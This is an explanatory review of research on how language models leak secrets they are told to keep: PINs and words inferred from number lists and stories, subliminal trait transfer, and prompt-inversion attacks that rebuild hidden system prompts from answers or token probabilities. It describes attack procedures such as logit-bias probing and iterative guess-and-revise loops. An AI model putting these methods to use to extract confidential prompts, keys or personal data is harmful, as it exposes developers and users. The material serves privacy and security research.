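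It is less clear whether people could spot the leaks in the secret-word stories. Holtzman and West say they could informally tell which stories had a secret behind them, but they ran no formal test with human readers. Sonnet's story is plainly about a violin, but a reader with no reason to suspect a secret would not treat that as a clue, because every story has to be about something. Avoidance of the secret word is even harder to notice, because the reader has to know what the model would normally have written.

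The reading about adoption is the best example of a trace that only a trained decoder has found. The one-digit secrets that Fairoze and colleagues recovered from the length and style of answers to real users' prompts are similar, because nobody would connect a slightly longer reply with the number 7. It is still unclear how many of the personal facts belong in this group. Giving the same emails to people, or to an untrained model like the reader in *InferPriv*, would show how much of the decoder's lead comes from clues that anyone could notice.

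## Why does keeping a secret leave a trace?

A model told to keep a number secret may avoid writing it anywhere, even in an unrelated list. Fairoze and colleagues call this *suppression* and propose it as the cause of the leak. A model that avoids one number has to write others more often, and a decoder can learn which ones. This fits much of what they found in commercial models' number lists. But it can't be the whole explanation, because models also leave traces of words that nobody told them to hide, and at least one small model writes its secret more often than chance.

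### Measuring suppression

The researchers count how often a model writes its secret among all the numbers of that length in its answers, then compare this with the rate for an even pick:

suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model writes the secret) ÷ (chance rate)

The chance rate is one in 100 for a two-digit secret and one in 10,000 for a four-digit one. A model that never writes its secret scores 1, a model that writes it as often as chance scores 0, and a model that writes it more often than chance gets a negative score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 with two-digit secrets, so it wrote its secret about once in 270 numbers instead of once in 100.

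No model picks numbers evenly, but this doesn't bias the score when researchers draw the secrets evenly. A model unaffected by its secret would still write some secrets too often and others too rarely, but its average score would be about zero.

The eight commercial models ranked in almost the same order by suppression as by leakage. The rank correlation was 0.95, where 1 means an identical order, and a match that close would occur by chance only about once in 900 times. However, most of the agreement comes from the gap between the models that leak and those that don't. Among the three leaky models the correlation is 0.50, which is not evidence of a link, because 0.5 is the weakest correlation, positive or negative, that two orderings of three items can have. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret slightly more than Opus did (0.69 against 0.63) but leaked less, leaving the decoder with 5.54 bits of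 uncertainty, compared with 4.18 for Opus.

The correlation also doesn't show that suppression causes the leak. Suppression and leakage could both depend on how closely a model follows its system prompt, because a model that makes little use of the prompt when it writes numbers will neither avoid the secret nor leak it.

Avoiding one number is also too weak a signal to explain the fast recoveries, as the earlier worked example showed. If Opus wrote its secret at 37 per cent of the normal rate and changed nothing else, each number would carry only about 0.004 bits. The frequencies of many other numbers must change too, as they did when Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42. The suppression score measures only how much probability the secret loses, but a decoder probably depends more on which numbers gain it.

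### Other numbers in the same prompt

If suppression causes the leak, a decoder should recover the protected number but not other numbers in the prompt. Fairoze and colleagues tested this with four kinds of prompt. Each prompt either presented the secret as a "secret code" or listed it as one line in a memory file. It also contained either three other numbers of the same length or a short biography with six numbers of mixed lengths. The table shows how often the decoder recovered the whole two-digit secret, which guessing would do 1 per cent of the time.

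| Model | Secret code, three other numbers | Secret code, biography | Memory file, three other numbers | Memory file, biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.9% | 54.2% | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 44.6% | 31.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 34.7% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.8% | 29.0% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
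| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

The decoder's guesses matched the unprotected numbers between 0.1 and 1.7 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Opus itself wrote the unprotected numbers roughly two to eleven times as often as the protected one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote the protected one.

These counts are stronger evidence for suppression than the decoder's failures. The decoder's task was to name the protected number, so its failure to name the unprotected numbers shows that it wasn't just picking up any number in the prompt. But a decoder trained to find one of the unprotected numbers might still have found a trace of it.

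The last column is closest to a real assistant, whose memory file might hold a PIN among dozens of other details. Fairoze and colleagues write that the decoder recovers the protected number far above chance in all four arrangements, but with two-digit secrets in the cluttered memory file, this is clearly true only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The signal disappeared for GPT-5.4 and Flash-Lite, although neither the memory file nor the biography alone removed it.

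Opus's 2.9 per cent is too close to chance to interpret, because each of the five runs tested only ten secrets and the results varied widely between runs. A larger, more sensitive test used four-digit secrets and covered only Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the cluttered memory file, the decoder recovered 0.3 per cent of Opus's secrets and 1.2 per cent of Gemini's, about 30 and 115 times the rate expected from guessing. So Opus's answers do contain a trace of the secret, though a very faint one.

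Holtzman and West suggest that clutter helps because an instruction-trained model adds little randomness of its own, so whatever stands out most in a short prompt decides choices that would otherwise be close to ties. A longer, more varied prompt might then hide the secret among other influences. They present this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where neither the biography nor the memory file reduced the leak.

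### Does a stricter instruction make the leak worse?

The suppression hypothesis makes an uncomfortable prediction. If a model leaks because it obeys the order to protect a number, a more forceful order should make the number easier to recover. Fairoze and colleagues tested five wordings:

- The formal policy calls the secret a "protected value" and forbids the model to write it, paraphrase it, encode it or confirm a guess.
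- Another version gives the rules first and puts the secret at the end.
- The standard instruction is the one from their main experiments.
- The one-line version states the secret and asks the model to keep it private.
- The memory file lists the secret as an account PIN and ends with a general note about confidentiality.

For each model, the researchers trained a decoder on answers given under the standard instruction, then used it unchanged on answers given under all five instructions. The table shows the percentage of digits in two-digit secrets that each decoder identified correctly, where chance is 10 per cent.

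| Model | Formal policy | Secret at the end | Standard | One line | Memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.3% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 49.1% | 42.0% | 17.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 69.5% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.6% | 14.2% | 23.1% | 24.1% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
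| GPT-5.4 nano | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

On Opus, accuracy in recovering the secret number rises from 5.4 per cent with the one-line instruction to 64.3 per cent with the formal policy. Suppression also rises, because Opus hardly avoids the number under the casual wordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoids its secret almost completely under every wording, and the secret is about equally easy to recover under all of them. A developer who wrote the formal policy to be safe would have made the secret easier to recover on Opus and GPT-5.4, and would have made no difference on Gemini.

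The low scores probably exaggerate how safe the casual wordings are. The decoder learned from answers given under the standard instruction, so it may fail when a different wording leaves a different trace. The experiment with other numbers in the prompt suggests that this happened. In that experiment, the decoder recovered Opus's whole secret 23.3 per cent of the time when it was in a memory file, so it got at least 23.3 per cent of the digits right. In the wording test, it got only 4.5 per cent of the digits right with a memory file, probably because the decoders in the earlier experiment had trained on answers from memory-file prompts. An attacker who guessed that a victim used a memory file could do the same.

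This problem can't explain the results for the formal policy. The decoder wasn't trained on answers given under the policy either, yet it did better on them than on answers given under the instruction it was trained on. The increase from 43.3 to 64.3 per cent on Opus is therefore the best evidence that stricter wording increases the leak. But it comes from a single run with ten secrets, and the policy differs from the standard instruction in length and vocabulary as well as strictness.

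### The opposite result on Qwen

Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated their five-way test on Qwen3-8B and found that stricter instructions reduced the leak. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time on this test.

| Instruction to Qwen3-8B | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Do not reveal the password | 79.2% |
| Do not let the password affect the numbers | 60.0% |
| Act as if there were no password | 50.4% |
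| The output will be audited for leakage | 44.0% |

The "stricter" instructions differ between the two studies. The formal policy that made Opus leak more is mostly a longer list of things the model must not write, with no instruction to choose its numbers as though the secret were absent. Two of the instructions given to Qwen include that requirement, and the audit warning points to the same problem. A model can follow the policy perfectly by avoiding 73, but doing so would break an instruction not to let the password affect the numbers. Neither group tried the other's wording, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

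The attackers also differ. A decoder trained under one wording can gain or lose accuracy when the wording changes, even if the leak is unchanged. Likelihood scoring is less affected because the attacker puts the victim's own instruction into each candidate prompt. The drop from 79.2 to 44.0 per cent is therefore more likely to reflect a real reduction in the information the lists carried. Qwen's task was also easier for the attacker, who chose among five options instead of naming an unknown number.

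Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini tend to avoid the secret in their answers, but Qwen favors it. Qwen writes its PIN about twenty times as often as it would if it picked uniformly at random from all 10,000 numbers, so its suppression score by the formula above would be about −19.

This suggests a way to reconcile the two findings, though it is a conjecture. A secret in the context may pull a model's answers towards it, while an instruction to protect the secret may push them away. The leak would then depend on how far the answers are from neutral in either direction. If the pull is stronger in Qwen, a firmer instruction brings its answers closer to neutral and reduces the leak. If the push is stronger in Opus, a firmer instruction moves its answers further from neutral and increases the leak.

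Both effects occur in the stories that Holtzman and West collected. An ordinary instruction to keep the word secret weakened the stories' resemblance to it on most models, and a stricter instruction reversed that resemblance.

Qwen's exact copies of the PIN fit the conjecture less well. They appeared in 2 to 4 per cent of lists under all four instructions, so the stricter wordings must have reduced the leak by changing the other numbers, which a simple pull towards the PIN doesn't predict. To test the conjecture, researchers could run all nine wordings on one open model, using both the suppression measure and likelihood scoring for each. They should also include a prompt that states the number with no secrecy instruction, which neither group reported for its number lists.

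### Traces of words that nobody is hiding

Semantic leakage in prose is clearer evidence that a model can leak information without being told to keep it secret. GPT-4o's guess that a man who likes koalas eats eucalyptus leaves could be a clumsy attempt to build a consistent picture of him. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this explanation in *Guilt by Association* with prompts that said Henry likes koalas and then asked for Michael's favourite food.

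Researchers gave nine models 246 such concepts and compared each answer with one from a prompt that didn't mention the concept. All nine models still gave answers closer in meaning to the concept more than half the time, so having the word in the context was enough to cause a leak. Four of the models leaked more when the concept belonged to the other person.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues wrote sentences in which someone either shopped at a cosmetics store or only walked past one, then measured how likely four base models were to continue with "She" or "He". Walking past the store shifted the probabilities towards the stereotype 81 per cent as much as shopping there. In the models' written answers about the person's gender, concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" responses from 14.2 to 34.8 per cent even when the person only passed by.

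A word in the context can affect a model's choices even when the model has no reason to use it. A memory file contains many such words, most of them unrelated to the email the assistant is writing. But the traces these words leave follow obvious associations in meaning, so they don't explain why a list of numbers changes when the secret is 7312.

### Inside the model

A language model processes its context in a series of steps called layers. Each layer passes thousands of intermediate values, called activations, to the next. Researchers with an open model's weights can check whether these activations contain a secret while the model writes about something else.

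Bhardwaj and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, on 90 PINs and tested them on 30 others. They took the activations from the point where Qwen3-8B begins its list. The best probe predicted the first digit of the PIN correctly 97.8 per cent of the time. Across all four digits, the best probes averaged about 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 13.5 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

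The model therefore still has the PIN available when it starts to write unrelated numbers. This is expected, since the model would need the PIN to recognise a request for it. A successful probe shows that the PIN is present, but the model might not use it to choose its numbers.

To look for a causal effect, the researchers took the average difference between Qwen's activations with and without a PIN in its prompt. Adding this difference while Qwen wrote a list without a PIN raised detection by as much as 80 percentage points. Removing it while Qwen had a PIN lowered detection by up to 50 points. These were the largest effects in a search over many PINs, layers and strengths, and the average effect across the whole search was about zero. Some internal directions can clearly change the leak, but the experiments don't explain how it normally arises.

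Work on forbidden topics shows a similar gap between what a model represents and what it writes. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for descriptions, sometimes telling it not to mention a related concept, such as a white bear in an arctic scene. Probes detected the concept much more easily when it was forbidden than when the prompt left it out, though generally less easily than when the prompt asked for it. The answers moved only slightly towards the forbidden concept, by 0.012 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Ramnauth and Scassellati say their results are correlational and don't establish what role the hidden representation plays.

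*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) provides better causal evidence about how a model avoids a word. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B, an older relative of Qwen3-8B, 2,500 questions that each had one natural answer and told it not to use that answer. For example, it had to name the capital of France without writing "Paris". The model broke the instruction in 44 per cent of samples when it was already very likely to give the forbidden answer, and in 5 per cent when it was unlikely to.

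The instruction took effect in the last few of the model's 28 layers. When Rana replaced the activations there with ones from a run without the instruction, the probability of the forbidden word rose by up to 0.38 in cases where the instruction had worked. Doing the same in early layers had no effect.

In 27 per cent of failures, telling the model not to use a word made the word more likely. This supports the idea of a pull and a push within one model, and it fits Qwen3-8B's tendency to copy its PIN. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) likewise found that forbidden words became more accessible just after the instruction. They traced part of the effect to a few components in the middle layers that amplify the forbidden word, while early layers suppress it. Rana identified late layers instead, so the location may depend on the model or the task.

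Neither study included unrelated random numbers. Avoiding "Paris" when it is the answer to the question is much harder than leaving 73 out of a list, and different components may be responsible for each.

### Owls, numbers and linked tokens

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) offers another possible explanation for how a secret affects unrelated numbers. In the study, a "teacher" model that prefers owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too.

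The teacher's lists must carry some trace of the owl for the student to learn from, and that trace is a case of statistical leakage, even though an attacker recovering a secret from a prompt involves no student. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues examined number lists that Qwen-2.5 7B wrote after being told to love a particular animal. For most of the animals, the frequencies of certain numbers were enough to identify the one named in the prompt. Nobody had told the model to hide the animal, so suppression can't explain this trace.

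Zur and colleagues propose that certain tokens become linked in training, an effect they call *token entanglement*. A model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from activations with only a few thousand dimensions, so it can't adjust every token's score independently. Raising the probability of "owl" therefore also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". The link appears to work in both directions. When they told the model that it loved the number 23, the probability of it naming the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1 to 90 per cent.

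If entanglement applies to secrets, a model can't lower the probability of 73 without changing the probabilities of the tokens linked to it, and a decoder could learn the whole pattern. This would explain why so many numbers shift at once, and why models from different families respond differently to the same PIN. It is a conjecture, since the work on entanglement used animals and trained preferences, not protected numbers.

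Later research makes it less likely that entanglement is a general explanation:

- *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* shows that the transfer from teacher to student doesn't need entanglement across the whole vocabulary. It depends on a small set of "divergence tokens", the rare points where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens.
- Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured how well the similarity between tokens' output vectors predicts which numbers go with which animals. The average correlation was only 0.188 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fell to 0.108 in the 70-billion version.
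- *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a cheap training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. It also finds that minor changes to the context can greatly change the size of the effect.
- *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the idea some support. In an artificial set-up where researchers could control the link between tokens, removing the link removed the leak completely. The effect was small for a preference carried by ordinary number lists, and the paper doesn't claim that entanglement is the main cause there.

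Velmurugan also tested two small Qwen3 models, which split a number such as 087 into separate digits. Velmurugan scored every digit in sequence and found no positive link between animals and numbers. Qwen3-8B, the main model that Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked, belongs to the same family. If it splits numbers in the same way, it has no single token for 7312 that could be linked to a token for 4408. The PIN would have to change the probabilities of individual digits, depending on the digits already written. That could still produce a recognisable list, but through a different mechanism from the one proposed for owls.

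### Do stronger models leak more?

Fairoze and colleagues argue that a model leaks more as it gets better at following instructions. Their most direct evidence comes from OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. They are all the same size, so any difference between them comes from the training. For two-digit secrets, the decoder's remaining uncertainty was 2.91 bits on the base model and 1.37 bits on the final one. With no leak, it would be 6.64 bits.

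Two training stages accounted for almost all of the drop in uncertainty. Training on example answers removed 0.98 bits, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers removed another 0.52. A stage between them, which trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, made almost no difference.

But the base model had already leaked about 3.7 bits, more than twice what the later training added. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so it probably didn't leak because it was obeying an order to keep the secret. It may have repeated the number in some of its answers, or its answers may have been drawn toward the number, as Qwen's are. The 1.37 bits left on the final OLMo model are also fewer than the 4.18 left on Opus, although Opus is more capable. The commercial models' ranking on a public leaderboard is no better guide, because it correlates with digit variety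 only when both Opus and Flash-Lite are included.

Results for ordinary semantic leakage also suggest that training affects how much a model leaks. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* found that Llama models trained to follow instructions leaked more than the base versions. On one measure, where 50 per cent means no leak, the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 69.6 per cent and the instruction-trained version scored 78.1 per cent.

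The evidence about model size is harder to interpret. In the two-story test, Holtzman and West detected no leak from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but accuracy was 84 per cent with 70 billion. For Google's Gemma 3, accuracy was 59 per cent with 4 billion parameters and 83 to 84 per cent with 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend more closely to the system prompt and write more varied stories.

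By default, the model that wrote the stories in this study also guessed the secret words. A small model might fail the test because its stories contain no trace of the secret, or because it can't recognise the trace. Opus identified DeepSeek's secret words more accurately than DeepSeek did, so the reader's skill matters. Having Opus read the small models' stories would separate the two explanations. The three Llama models also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

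Other comparisons of model size give conflicting results. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) began with the hypothesis that smaller models would leak less, and Holtzman and West cite it as finding that larger models leak more. But in the school-bus study, the instruction-trained Llama 3 scored 78.1 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 76.3 per cent with 70 billion on the same measure. That study compared each answer directly with the concept, so the result didn't depend on a small model's ability to guess.

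There is some evidence that stronger models can keep a word out of their output. Researchers at Anthropic reported in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that models represent a word they have been told to think about even while they write an unrelated sentence. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation faded to its normal level by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the output. The researchers suggest that capable models may simply be more confident about the next token, and that this confidence outweighs everything else. A list of random numbers has no obviously correct next token, which may be why the later Opus 4.6 still leaks when it writes such a list.

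Small models can also leak secrets to an attacker who scores the likelihood of their text instead of reading it. Bhardwaj and colleagues used this method to detect PINs in single lists from Qwen3-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini and OLMo-2-7B, which are about the size of the Llama models whose stories seemed safe. Those experiments used different models and secrets, so they don't prove that the small Llama models' stories contain a trace. Finding out would require scoring the same stories under each possible secret word, which anyone with the published weights could do.

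## Can a hidden system prompt be rebuilt from normal answers?

An outsider can often rebuild the gist of a hidden system prompt from an assistant's normal answers, but rarely its exact words. A system prompt is harder to hide than a PIN because it is meant to change what the assistant writes, whereas a developer loses nothing by making the answers independent of a PIN. If an instruction to act as a cheerful travel agent works, the answers read like a travel agent's, and anyone who reads them learns roughly what the instruction was.

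Recovering the full text of a system prompt is much harder than recovering a PIN because nobody can list and score every possible page of instructions. The attacker needs a program that writes a likely prompt. Researchers call this program an *inverter* and the task *prompt inversion*. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) and *Just Ask* (2026) describe a different, better-known kind of attack, in which the attacker's requests try to make the model reveal its prompt.

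### Working backwards from probabilities

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, trained a small language model to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities another model assigned to every possible next token. They paired about two million prompts, typically some twenty words long, with the next-token probabilities from Llama 2, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The small model recovered word for word 27 per cent of the prompts held back from training when it used the base model's probabilities, and 23 per cent when it used the chat version's.

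Much of the information about the prompt is in the probabilities of tokens that the model almost never writes. The thousand most likely tokens held 98 per cent of the probability on average. But in a smaller version of the experiment, an inverter given only those thousand probabilities scored 21 on BLEU, compared with 39 for one given all 32,000. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

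Someone who sees only text can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the first tokens. This is slow, because a token with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million answers. Some services offer a faster way through a setting called *logit bias*, which lets a customer add a bonus to a chosen token's score. The attacker sets the temperature to zero and searches for the smallest bonus that makes the chosen token the model's top choice. That bonus equals the gap between the chosen token's score and the original top token's score. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) estimates that repeating this search for every token in the vocabulary takes hundreds of thousands of queries for a single prompt.

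Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a way to rebuild hidden prompts from far fewer probabilities. All the token scores come from a few thousand activations, so about as many probabilities carry the same information as the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers estimate that about 4,600 probabilities would be enough, instead of 100,277. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, conclude that the activations in GPT-2, a small early model, are as sensitive as the original text.

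The compact form let Nazir and colleagues feed their inverter the probabilities at up to 64 successive points in an answer instead of just one. The inverter recovered 51 per cent of prompts exactly from the chat version of Llama 2, more than double the earlier rate. It could recover some words of a prompt only several tokens into the answer. In one case, it identified "afraid" in the prompt after "fear" had appeared in the answer.

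The same inverter scored 79 on BLEU for short prompts of the kind a user types, but only 8 and 11 on two public collections of system prompts. The researchers think the low scores are because later training discourages models from revealing system messages. The inverter had also been trained on a different kind of text, and it improved after they tuned it on fifty prompts from each collection.

### Reading only the text

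An attacker with black-box access has to work from text, and a single answer contains too little information. When Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on single answers, it recovered no prompts exactly. Zhang and colleagues gave their inverter 64 answers to each hidden prompt, and it recovered 21 per cent of the short prompts from Llama 2's chat version, close to the 23 per cent that Morris and colleagues recovered using the probabilities for one token. Increasing the number of answers from 64 to 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7.

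To attack system prompts, Zhang and colleagues asked the assistant for four lists of sixteen items each: short sentences describing itself, questions a user could ask it, situations in which it would be useful, and sentences comparing it with ChatGPT. They trained the inverter on GPT-3.5's answers under 25,000 system prompts, which GPT-3.5 had also written, based on the names and descriptions of real apps.

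A curious customer might send any of these requests, and a filter would have no reason to block them. But an assistant that describes itself is likely to paraphrase its instructions, so much of what the inverter used was probably direct disclosure rather than statistical leakage. The results are therefore weak evidence of what someone could learn from, for example, an assistant's emails about deliveries.

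Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, get by with five answers and no training:

1. They show the five answers to GPT-3.5 and ask for five guesses at the prompt.
2. They run each guess as a prompt and measure how many words the result shares with the original answers.
3. They ask GPT-3.5 to describe how the result differs from the originals and to revise the guess accordingly.
4. They keep the best guesses, repeat the revision for five rounds and choose the guess with the highest score.

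This method resembles likelihood scoring but uses word overlap instead of probabilities. It takes 230 queries per prompt, but the attacker can send them to a public model and needs only the first five answers from the victim's assistant.

Using several answers helps separate the content of the prompt from details that happen to appear in one answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 inferred a prompt about start-up ideas from a single answer, and its guess included customer service and cybersecurity, which were in the answer but not in the prompt. With five answers, it left them out. The method fails when the answers are all alike. One system prompt told the model to draw whatever object the user named, using only keyboard characters. All five answers were the same drawing of a cat, and the recovered prompt asked for a drawing of a cat.

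An attacker who has the model's weights can use the model itself to help rebuild the prompt. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert answers into the internal form in which the model receives a prompt. The model then writes the prompt out. They first trained the network to produce similar results for different answers to the same prompt, so that random differences between answers would not affect its output. They tested the method on 500 synthetic system prompts, using eight answers from Llama 2's chat version for each. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, approved 94 per cent of the reconstructions, though only two of the 500 were exact. The method of Zhang and colleagues scored 79 per cent in the same test.

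*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trains an inverter from scratch on text that the target model generates. The inverter learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so it works backwards from the answer to the prompt. The paper reports better scores than earlier methods on word-level measures. The inverter can also propose several prompts for one answer, all of which get similar responses from the target. An attacker who has only that answer can't tell which of them is the real one.

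The table shows what the main methods assume.

| Method | Needed from the victim | Training prompts | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | About 2 million | Probabilities, or text with logit bias |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities at up to 64 points in an answer | About 2 million | Probabilities, or text with logit bias |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 short answers | 25,000 for system prompts | Text only |
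| Li and Klabjan | 5 answers | None | Text only, plus a public model |
| Ye and colleagues | 8 answers | 15,000 | Full weights |

An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses is better off with a text-based inverter. Zhang and colleagues' text-based inverter, trained on GPT-3.5, had a BLEU score of 20 on GPT-4's answers, compared with 37 on GPT-3.5's. Nazir and colleagues found that their probability-based inverter, trained on Llama 2, did much worse on Mistral 7B than the text-based one. They suggest that it had learned features of the probabilities specific to Llama 2.

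### Same words, same meaning or same behaviour

A reconstruction can match the original prompt's words, its meaning, or the behaviour it produces, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the others. These are the scores that Zhang and colleagues report for system prompts:

| Prompts tested | BLEU | Token F1 | Cosine similarity | Judge expects similar outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
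| Synthetic | 36.8 | 73.8 | 98.1 | 99.0% |
| Role-playing | 2.1 | 28.8 | 83.9 | 77.2% |
| Role-playing, after tuning on 50 examples | 14.7 | 47.9 | 92.0 | 54.5% |
| Real, from OpenAI's GPT Store | 6.4 | 37.6 | 89.9 | 65.5% |

Results are best on the synthetic prompts because GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and test prompts in the same format. The real prompts better show how well an actual attack would work, although there were only 29 of them.

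BLEU and token F1 measure wording. Token F1 combines the share of the reconstruction's tokens that appear in the original with the share of the original's tokens that appear in the reconstruction. Even unrelated prompts share many words, and *SpliTEE* (2026) found an average token F1 of about 21 across all pairs of 500 prompts. The 37.6 for real system prompts is closer to that score than to a perfect match. The baseline varies with the length and style of the prompts, so 21 is only a rough guide.

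Cosine similarity compares the meanings of two texts by comparing their sentence embeddings. The scores depend heavily on the embedding model. Li and Klabjan's reconstructions scored 90.1 with one OpenAI embedding model and 71.2 with a newer one. On the older model, which Zhang and colleagues also used, even bad guesses score well. When Morris and colleagues had GPT-3.5 guess prompts from a list of likely next tokens, its guesses had a token F1 of only 19 but a cosine similarity of 75. A score of 84 or 90 is less impressive compared with that 75. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting the measure because nearly everything scores high on it.

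The last column comes closest to measuring behaviour, but GPT-4o only read the original and rebuilt prompts and predicted whether they would produce similar outputs. Tuning the inverter on fifty role-playing prompts brought the rebuilt prompts closer to the originals in wording and meaning, yet the share that GPT-4o accepted fell from 77 to 55 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, because GPT-4o often rejects prompts that are nearly the same. A better test would run both prompts on the same questions and compare the answers.

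Li and Klabjan inferred prompts from marketing plans, video game designs and song lyrics, adapted them to new subjects, and ran them. Volunteers preferred the resulting text to text from standard templates in 66 of 84 votes. This suggests that a recovered prompt can be useful to a copycat, but it doesn't show that the original prompt would have produced similar text.

### How a good score can hide a missing secret

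Suppose a shop's assistant has this system prompt:

> You are Marlow, the support assistant for an online shoe shop. Answer questions about orders in a friendly tone and keep replies short. Approve refunds up to £85 without asking a manager. Use the key QX7T41 to open the refund database.

An inverter returns this:

> You are Robin, the support assistant for an online shoe shop. Answer questions about orders in a friendly tone and keep replies short. Approve refunds up to £50 without asking a manager. Use the key AB1234 to open the refund database.

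The reconstruction matches 38 of the 41 words, so its word-level F1 score is 93. A competitor could use it to build a very similar assistant, and most customers would notice only the different name. But the three wrong words are the name, the refund limit and the key. The key is the only part a thief would want, yet an attacker who recovered only the key would score about 5.

Morris and colleagues inserted personal details into prompts, and their inverter recovered up to 87 per cent of the countries but only 1 to 2 per cent of the surnames. One likely reason is that a country often determines the answer, as in a question about the capital of Uzbekistan, while a surname usually makes no difference. Countries are also far fewer and more familiar than surnames. Another prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck must have won the Nobel Prize in 1937 because *Of Mice and Men* came out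 that year. The reconstruction was the same kind of question, but with J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye*, 1951 and the Pulitzer Prize.

A reconstruction can also leave out a prompt's rules. One of the real prompts that Zhang and colleagues tested instructs an assistant to call itself GitHub Copilot, follow Microsoft's content policies, and respond to questions unrelated to software with a reminder that it is a programming assistant. The prompt also identifies the underlying model as GPT-4. The reconstruction has the right name and a fair summary of the tasks, but it omits the rules about content policies and unrelated questions, and it doesn't mention GPT-4. It also adds a claim, not in the original, that the assistant was trained on a vast collection of code.

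A rule that applies only in certain situations leaves little trace in a model's answers until someone triggers it. Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt that makes the model act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and as a technology forecaster after that. An attacker who doesn't know the keyword would recover only the historian instruction.

Someone who suspects a rule can test for it. If the shop's assistant decides refunds on the spot, a customer could find the limit by asking for different amounts, and seven yes-or-no decisions are enough to identify one of 128 possible limits. The key is different because it doesn't determine any reply the customer sees. Its only effect on the text would be a faint statistical trace, like the ones PINs leave in lists of numbers, and an inverter trained to write plausible prompts is poorly suited to detecting it. The inverter would probably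 make up something that looks like a key.

Some differences between prompts can't be recovered from the answers. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce the answer 2. Two system prompts with identical output distributions would be equally useful to a competitor, but one of them might contain a credential that the answers wouldn't reveal.

### Checking for a prompt that is already known

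The studies in the first table attacked models released in 2024 or earlier, so their success rates may not apply to current assistants. Under the same settings, Nazir and colleagues recovered 33 per cent of prompts exactly from Llama 3's instruction-trained version and 45 per cent from Llama 2's chat version. They suggest that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training makes inversion harder, but Fairoze and colleagues argue that more capable models leak more about protected numbers. Both could be true of the same model if training teaches it to repeat less of its prompt and to avoid a protected value more consistently.

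There is better evidence on somewhat newer models for an easier task, which is to check whether an assistant is using a particular prompt. A company might do this if it suspected a rival of copying its prompt. Levin and colleagues published a test for it in 2025, called Prompt Detective. It needs no training and works from text alone:

1. The tester puts the same questions, several times each, to the suspect assistant and to a copy of the model running the known prompt.
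2. Software converts every answer into a sentence embedding, averages the embeddings for each assistant and measures how similar the two averages are.
3. The software pools the two assistants' answers to each question, divides them at random into two new groups and measures the similarity again. It repeats this many times.
4. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random divisions produce averages as dissimilar as the real ones, the tester concludes that the prompts are different.

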